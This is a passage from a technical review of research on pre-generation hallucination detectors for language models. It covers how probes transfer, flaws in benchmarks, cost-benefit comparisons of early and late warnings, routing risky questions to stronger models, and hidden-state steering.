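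Some of the transfer also comes from answers that are not hallucinations. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as wrong, and these replies had the lowest scores. Excluding them would show how well the probe detects false statements.

The probabilities of the first answer token, another prompt signal, may transfer better than the hidden states. Seo and colleagues asked the model to answer in one word and used the average probability of its top candidates. On ParaRel, this scored 0.692 in the usual test, far below the hidden-state probe's 0.888, but on unseen topics it scored 0.731 and the probe 0.703. It also scored slightly higher than the probe on the reduced versions of Mintaka and HotpotQA, though not on Explain. Its scores probably fall less than the probe's because a single number leaves little room for shortcuts based on topic.

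### Benchmarks that put the answers in the prompt

Some benchmarks have a more basic flaw. In HaluEval, for example, ChatGPT wrote a false answer for each correct one. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) report in *PARALLAX* that the usual way of running HaluEval and three other collections places both the right and the wrong answer in the prompt. The model under test then processes text that somebody else wrote, and the label depends on differences between the two texts. Calling a detector in this setting "pre-generation" would be misleading, since its input already contains the answers.

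The effect shows up in a simple measure of how similar the words of the false answer are to those of the reference answer. This measure had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.71 on a medical one and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The 0.98 shows that the two kinds of answer differ in wording. It isn't the score of a usable text-only detector, because the measure uses the reference answer, which no real detector would have.

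The paper's more convincing test used the same detector on HaluEval with and without the flaw. Its own probe, which reads hidden states at the answer, scored 0.96 in the original set-up but 0.62 when Llama-3.3-70B wrote its own answers. If this result holds more widely, a high score on HaluEval is almost no evidence that a detector will work on a model's own errors.

Results differed between two collections of freely generated answers. Trained probes reached about 0.91 on HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields. Wording may account for part of that score, since the similarity measure scores 0.77 there in the main results, though it is reported as near 0.50 elsewhere in the same study. On RAGTruth, Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, and they call the benchmark unsolved, but their own results include scores of 0.39 and 0.78. They used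 only 500 examples from RAGTruth, while Rathmayr and colleagues reached almost 0.9 after training on 15,090, so the near-chance scores are probably due at least partly to too little training data.

### Whether another model's hidden states work as well

If a prompt probe only measures properties of the question, a probe on Llama's hidden states should predict Qwen's mistakes about as well as a probe on Qwen's own states. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tested this in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using only the last token of each question.

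On the full test sets, a model's own states were not generally better than another model's at predicting its mistakes. They did equally well on maths, and on factual questions for two of the three models. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result on MMLU with two larger models fine-tuned to predict correctness. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's mistakes better than Llama3-70B did, and removing the answers from the input revealed no special self-knowledge either.

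However, the three smaller models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions. If Llama's states reflect that Llama lacks a fact, they will usually also predict that Qwen lacks it. Equal scores could therefore mean that neither model's states contain information about its own knowledge, or that both do and the two models mostly lack the same facts.

To separate these possibilities, Ashuach and colleagues scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. All the probes did worse on these questions. A model's own states now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but still had no advantage on maths. The advantage was largest in the later layers, where one would expect to see the results of recall.

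This is the best evidence here that prompt states contain something specific to the model. At least one model's states must hold information about its own knowledge, because two probes that measured only the question would get the same score. But the 5% advantage doesn't measure how much a detector gains from using the right model. The two models' outcomes are always opposite on these questions, so if Llama's states reflect what Llama knows, that information would mislead a probe predicting Qwen's outcomes. Some of the advantage could come from this effect.

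### Why difficulty still counts

A defender of prompt detectors can accept most of this and still argue that a detector may estimate a model's hallucination risk by any method that works. If a model is bad at medieval history, a detector is right to warn about questions on that subject. The text-only detectors above were also trained on the model's own mistakes, so they had learned where that model is weak.

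There is also evidence that probes measure difficulty for the model and not just difficulty in general. Lugoloobi and colleagues used competition maths problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Linear probes predicted the human ratings with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 and the model's own success rate with 0.40 to 0.64, so general difficulty is easier to find in the hidden states. (An earlier study, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), found a correlation of 0.88 for human ratings on such problems.) But a probe trained on the success of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, predicted that model's failures better than the human ratings did, at every level of reasoning effort.

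TF-IDF reached correlations of only 0.25 to 0.47 with the success rates, so the probes used more than word matching. But their advantage shrank when the model reasoned for longer. With GPT-OSS-20B, the linear probe's AUROC on maths fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, where TF-IDF scored 0.58.

This defence works as long as users' questions resemble those in training. It fails when users bring a new topic or format, and it doesn't help when two questions are equally difficult but the model can answer only one. Li, Shung and Stadie's fine-tuned models could sometimes make such distinctions, but most prompt detectors are much simpler.

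### Generation-time probes have the same problem

This is a reason to prefer detectors that read the answer only if they pass the same tests, and often they don't. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes, which read the exact answer tokens, failed to generalize across datasets. They concluded that models encode truthfulness in several task-specific ways.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained their answer-reading probe on each of six datasets and tested it on the other five. The 30 resulting AUROCs average 0.50, which is chance level. The highest, 0.725, came from training on HaluEval and testing on HaluBench. A probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.307 on HaluBench, so the pattern it had linked to errors was more common in correct answers there. The exact figures are doubtful, because the probe's score on HaluEval itself is 0.64 in this test and 0.96 in the main results. Still, there is little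 sign of a general hallucination signal.

Changing the detector doesn't reliably solve this. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang et al., 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including methods that use only text, token probabilities or hidden states. Which detectors worked depended on the dataset and the model. Access to hidden states raised the best achievable scores but did not consistently improve results.

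A probe that reads the answer can also use shortcuts, such as the answer's length or whatever the probe in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* relied on in the answer-anchored cases. A gap between prompt and answer probes on one dataset could therefore be partly due to different shortcuts. Reading the answer did help in Bhatnagar and colleagues' transfer tests, but these were again between fairly similar datasets.

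### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Four controls would go a long way towards showing what a prompt probe has learned.

| Control | What it removes | What could still explain a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Test on held-out datasets | Quirks of one dataset | Familiarity and general difficulty |
| Match questions for difficulty, topic and format | Differences between kinds of question | Fame of the entity, unless also matched |
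| Compare two models that know different facts | Everything that depends only on the question | Signals from the other model that mislead its probe |
| Sample each prompt repeatedly | Luck in a single answer | Any property of the question |

When matching questions for difficulty, it is better to use human ratings or other models' failure rates than the tested model's own. Matching on the tested model's failure rate removes the differences the probe should predict. Akarlar made a first attempt at a matched test by looking for a signal within single categories and found none, but each category had at most 22 prompts.

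Researchers can also remove simple properties from the hidden states directly. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) first finds that prompt length alone predicts better than chance whether a program will work. It then subtracts the part of each number in the hidden state that a linear function of length can predict, and trains the probe on the rest. Researchers could do the same for page views or human difficulty ratings, although a nonlinear trace of them might remain.

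The comparison of two models would be cleaner if both were copies of the same model. Researchers could teach one copy a set of new facts, leave the other unchanged, and ask both the same questions. Topic, format, wording and the fame of the subjects would then be identical, so a text-only detector with one score per question could do no better than chance (0.5) at picking the copy that will be wrong.

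Repeated sampling gives a better estimate of each question's hallucination risk, so researchers can check whether a prompt detector's score follows that risk among matched questions. It also lets them test a generation-time detector on right and wrong answers to the same prompt, as in Kirin's test. Because the question is the same, no shortcut in it can help the detector tell the answers apart.

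## What an early warning is worth

Detectors that read the answer are usually a little more accurate, but the model has to write the answer first. A warning based on the prompt arrives before the model has written anything, when a system can still avoid using that model, so it can be the better signal to act on even if it misses more errors.

### What each moment allows

| When the warning arrives | What the system can still do | Work already done |
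|---|---|---|
| After prefill | Decline to answer, search for documents, or send the question to a stronger model | One pass over the prompt |
| During decoding | Stop, mark a doubtful claim, or go back and sample that part again | Part of the answer |
| After the answer | Check it against sources, correct it or withdraw it | The whole answer |

Most responses to an early warning are also possible later. A system can write a draft, flag it as doubtful, and then search for documents, but this wastes the compute spent on the draft and keeps the user waiting longer. Timing matters more when the answer takes effect as the model writes it. Chat products usually show text as it appears, so a late warning may concern a sentence that the user has already read. An agent may already have run a faulty command by the time the warning comes.

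Roy and colleagues recommend prompt probes for such settings. Their examples include medical and legal questions, code in regulated industries, and systems that search for documents only when the risk is high. They tested none of these uses.

### A worked example

Suppose a model would get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. An early detector reads the prompt, catches 60% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 20% of the other questions. A late detector reads the finished answer, catches 75% and raises a false alarm on 15%. (These rates are invented for illustration.)

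| | Early detector | Late detector |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 120 | 150 |
| Errors missed | 80 | 50 |
| False alarms | 160 | 120 |
| Questions flagged | 280 | 270 |
| Answers written | 720 | 1,000 |

Say the system declines to answer every flagged question. If writing an answer costs $g$, a missed error $m$ and a false alarm $f$, the total costs are:

$$C_{\text{early}} = 720g + 80m + 160f, \qquad C_{\text{late}} = 1000g + 50m + 120f$$

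The early detector has the lower total loss when $280g > 30m + 40f$, where $g$ is the loss from writing one answer, $m$ the loss from a miss and $f$ the loss from a false alarm. If a false alarm is as bad as writing two answers, this holds only while a miss is less than about 6.7 times as bad as writing one.

In most uses a miss costs far more than that, because answers are cheap. *Scout Before You Route* (Milios and Pal, 2026) lists average costs for open models on nine benchmarks, ranging from $0.05 to $5.26 per 1,000 answers. At the highest price, skipping 280 answers saves about $1.47. The late detector is then the better choice whenever a miss costs more than five cents, even if false alarms cost nothing. If answers cost a hundred times as much, that threshold would still be only about five dollars.

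Saving time is often a better reason to use the early detector. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for five probes on 50 examples with Llama-2-7B. Writing an answer took an average of 4.33 seconds, and the probes took 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds. These probes read the hidden states of generated tokens, so they count as late detectors here. A product that waited for them before showing any text would delay all 1,000 answers by more than four seconds. With a prompt probe, 720 of them could start appearing right after prefill.

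The early detector also saves more when the flagged questions have long answers. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, Milios and Pal found that a single model's output was 11 to 121 times as long for a problem at the 90th percentile of length as for one at the 10th. Harder problems had longer answers on most of their maths and programming sets. If the 280 flagged answers in the example were each three times as long as the others, skipping them would avoid 54% of the generated text instead of 28%.

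Prompt probes may be least reliable in these cases, since the linear probe for GPT-OSS-20B did worse when the model reasoned for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained a small neural network, which recovered most of the lost performance at high reasoning effort, with an AUROC of 0.76, but did slightly worse than the linear probe at medium effort.

The value of a warning also depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model got only 50 of the 1,000 questions wrong, the same early detector would flag 220 questions, and only 30 of them would be errors. A detector that is useful for a weak model may therefore raise too many false alarms to be useful for a strong one, even with the same AUROC.

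### Using both detectors

One way to combine the detectors is to remove the 280 questions flagged early, let the model answer the other 720, and check those answers with the late detector. If the late detector keeps its usual rates, it catches 60 of the 80 errors in those answers and adds 96 false alarms. Together, the detectors miss 20 errors but raise 256 false alarms.

If a miss counts as a loss of ten answers and a false alarm as a loss of two, the total loss is 1,840 answers for the early detector alone, 1,740 for the late one and 1,432 for both. But the two detectors will tend to catch the same errors. In the worst case, the late detector catches only 30 of the 80 errors that the early one misses. With the same number of false alarms as before, the total loss from using both is then 1,732, so adding the early detector to the late one saves only eight answers.

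A system can also use the early warning to choose which answers get a check that takes more computation. With semantic entropy at ten samples per question, checking only the 280 flagged questions takes 2,800 samples instead of 10,000. If the check has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the late detector, it confirms 90 errors and wrongly flags 24 right answers. About 79% of the final flags are then correct, compared with 43% for the early detector alone, but the system misses 110 errors. This suits products in which false alarms are a serious problem.

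Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, worked out the general theory for choosing among several models. Routing picks one model before there is any answer. Cascading runs one model after another until an answer looks good enough. For routing, they prove that the best rule within a fixed budget is essentially to pick the model $i$ with the highest value of

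$$\hat q_i(x) - \lambda\,\hat c_i(x)$$

where $\hat q_i$ is the predicted quality of its answer to question $x$, $\hat c_i$ is the predicted cost, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. If a small model has a 60% chance of being right at a cost of 1, and a large one has a 90% chance at a cost of 10, the rule picks the large model when a correct answer is worth more than 30 units.

Their combined method can choose any model first, evaluate its answer, and then stop or choose another. It outperformed both routing and cascading alone, by up to 8% on RouterBench, a benchmark for choosing models, and 14% on SWE-Bench, a set of software tasks. The success of each strategy depends mostly on accurate estimates of answer quality, which routing needs before the answer is generated and cascading needs afterwards. Poor estimates of finished answers severely limit a cascade, even when its models complement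 each other well.

### Sending risky questions to another model

In the worked example, suppose flagged questions go to a stronger model that costs ten times as much per answer. The total cost is then 3,520 small-model answers with the early detector and 3,700 with the late one. The late detector costs only 5% more, and it sends the stronger model 30 more of the questions that the small model gets wrong. If the stronger model costs 28 times as much, the totals are equal. The more expensive the stronger model is, the less the cost of the small model's discarded answers matters.

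Bhatnagar and colleagues designed *DRIFT* for routing. The default model starts to answer while the probe scores the question, and high-risk questions go to a stronger model or a system that searches for documents. They estimate that the delay for a flagged question is shorter than the time it takes to generate one token, but they do not report the complete router's accuracy.

In a test of declining to answer instead, the probe used only the question to rank Qwen2.5-7B's TriviaQA answers by confidence. Accuracy was 85.7% over all questions, 91.6% after dropping the least confident 20%, and 97.7% after dropping 60%. Per 1,000 questions, the first 200 dropped would include 76 wrong answers and 124 right ones. Declining to answer loses those 124, whereas a stronger model would probably get most of them right. A detector with many false alarms is therefore more useful for routing questions to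 a stronger model than for deciding when to decline.

The exact gains are doubtful because Bhatnagar and colleagues report inconsistent figures. Elsewhere they give the same model's accuracy on TriviaQA as 56.7%. They also report an area of 0.875 under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions kept, but the points they report imply about 0.95.

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested a complete router that chose among two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort, using probes to predict each option's chance of success. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the router matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost. On the 2025 AIME, a harder competition with only 30 problems, it matched the best accuracy of 93.3% at a reported saving of 37%, although the reported costs of $1.15 and $1.75 imply 34%.

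On easier school maths, the router picked the small maths model, which scored 94.5% for $0.34, while GPT-OSS-20B at high effort scored 94.4% for $2.40. Always using the small model would have done just as well, so the MATH result is better evidence that a warning about individual questions is useful.

Milios and Pal used one small model to predict the success of all the candidate models. It processes the prompt without generating any text, and it also predicts how long each candidate's answer will be. On eight of nine datasets, using predicted lengths instead of each model's median length cut the cost by between 9% and 33% at equal accuracy. On LiveCodeBench, the router reached 90% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy at 49% of the cost of always using that model, compared with 69% when it used median lengths.

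Signals during generation can also save money. In *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model answers first, and the average log-probability of its tokens determines whether a 4-billion-parameter model should answer instead. On SQuAD, this matched the larger model's performance at 26.7% lower cost, without a trained router. The method runs the small model on every question, which is affordable because that model costs little to run.

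### Correcting the error instead of avoiding it

If hidden states show that an error is likely, changing them might lead the model to the right answer. Alnuhait and colleagues tried this in the first version of *FactCheckmate*. When their classifier estimated the probability of a factual answer at 0.3 or less, a second network added a vector to the last prompt token's hidden state at one layer, and the model answered from the changed state.

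To train the second network, they ran the model on each question it had answered wrongly, followed by the correct answer, and used the final hidden state as the target. For questions the model had answered correctly, the target was the original state.

GPT-4o then compared answers to Natural Questions with and without the adjustment. Alnuhait and colleagues report that adjusted outputs were 34.4% more factual on average. This figure is the difference between the two versions' win rates. It doesn't measure how many errors the adjustment removed, because one answer can be more factual than another even if both are wrong. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because they write that the unadjusted models won as few as 34% of comparisons. If that was their lowest share, the difference could not be more than 32 points.

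The reported overhead was small, averaging 3.16 seconds per run of 400 prompts. That is about 8 milliseconds per prompt, or 1.2% of the running time.

Roy and colleagues got a much worse result with a simpler method. They took the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers, and added a multiple of this vector to the last prompt token's state at the probe's best layer. They tried three strengths in each direction. In seven models, this corrected none of the wrong answers to TriviaQA questions.

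They suggest that the direction may accompany hallucination without causing it, or that a single change at one position and one layer may be too crude. They did not test changes at several positions or layers together, or models with more than 7 billion parameters.

A correction rate of exactly zero is also suspicious. Sampling alone should turn some wrong answers into right ones, yet Roy and colleagues report that the rate stayed at zero when the models sampled their answers. They do not report how often steering changed the answers at all. The steered text may have been garbled, or their exact-match rule may have rejected correct answers that contained extra words. The experiment is weak evidence that steering cannot work, but it gives no reason to rely on steering.

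A more basic problem is that a signal can detect a risk without containing the information needed to remove it. A direction that separates right answers from wrong ones may reflect how obscure or difficult a question is. Moving the hidden state for the Myanmar question along that direction might make the model more confident, but it would not supply the name Naypyidaw. Roy and colleagues added the same vector to every question, so it could not contain the answer to any particular one. *FactCheckmate*'s second network can produce a different vector for each question, which may be why it had some effect.

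Even a vector tailored to the question helps only if the information is available. If the model never learned the fact, the system needs a document or another model. If the fact is stored but hard to recall, more reasoning may be enough, as it often was in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. A hidden-state change can also prevent a false statement without finding the fact, by making the model decline to answer, as it did with Gemma's unknown-entity feature.

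Models that answer questions about images may be easier to correct, because the image often contains the answer. In *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Sun and colleagues edit the prompt's stored keys and values, which later tokens attend to. They do this only once, during prefill, with separate directions for the image and the text. They report fewer hallucinated objects than with methods that intervene throughout decoding. So a change before the first answer token can reduce hallucination in some settings, even though Roy and colleagues' method did not.

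### When the hidden states are out of reach

All the probes in this section need access to a model's hidden states. A company can read these states in a model it runs itself, and anyone can read them in an open model. Customers of a closed model usually receive only its text, sometimes with token probabilities.

*LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal states an open model computes from the prompt to predict whether other models will answer correctly. For 11 large models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the predictor had an average AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.804 for the best method that used only the question's text. Processing the prompt with the open model added 0.76% to the cost and 0.79% to the response time. At its best, the router, which uses these predictions to choose a model for each question, closed 46% of the gap between the best single model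 and a perfect choice for every question, and cost 74% less than the most expensive model.

The test pooled ten benchmarks, which can inflate both scores, so the advantage over the text-only methods is more informative than the 0.856 score alone. An open model's internal states can indicate what kinds of question GPT-5 tends to get wrong, but they cannot directly show what information GPT-5 has learned.

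Varshney and colleagues used benchmark questions, so their results do not show how such a router would perform in a live service. Even a perfect detector could not route every question to a model that answers it correctly, because all 11 models got the same 14% of questions wrong. For those questions, a system would have to find more information or decline to answer.
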